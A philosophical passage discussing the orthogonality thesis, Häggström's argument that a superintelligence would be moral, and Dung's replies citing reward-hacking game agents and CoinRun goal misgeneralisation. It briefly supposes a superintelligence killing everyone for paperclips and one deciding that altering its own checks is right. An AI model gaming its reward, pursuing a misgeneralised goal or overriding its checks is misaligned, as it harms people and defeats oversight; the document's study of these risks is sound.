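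Olle Häggström has constructed an argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first assumption, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the third, the link between judgement and motivation.

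Dung answers that the link between moral judgement and motivation is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the link know that a person could lecture brilliantly on ethics and feel no inclination to be good, but they say that such a person isn't really making moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

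Dung also argues from current practice that a system's final goal, which he takes its reward function to determine, is independent of its skill. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward function very well, including a pointless one, and some game-playing agents have learned to go round in circles collecting points. The CoinRun agent shows that a reward function doesn't reliably determine an agent's goal. This adds to the worry, because a capable agent's goal can follow a bad reward function or depart from a good one. Dung leaves open whether every reward function could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

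Orthogonality still allows designers to give a capable machine good goals. Bostrom notes that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Designers could try to build an agent that wants to find out what is good and then do it, much as coherent extrapolated volition would have a machine work out what humanity would want. Such an agent would have the motive that the paperclip-maker lacks, so the moral reasoning that Müller and Cannon expect of it would affect what it did. But its designers would first have to decide what it should treat as evidence of goodness. If it reflected for a long time and concluded that altering the checks was right, they would also have to decide whether it had taught them something about ethics or needed repair.
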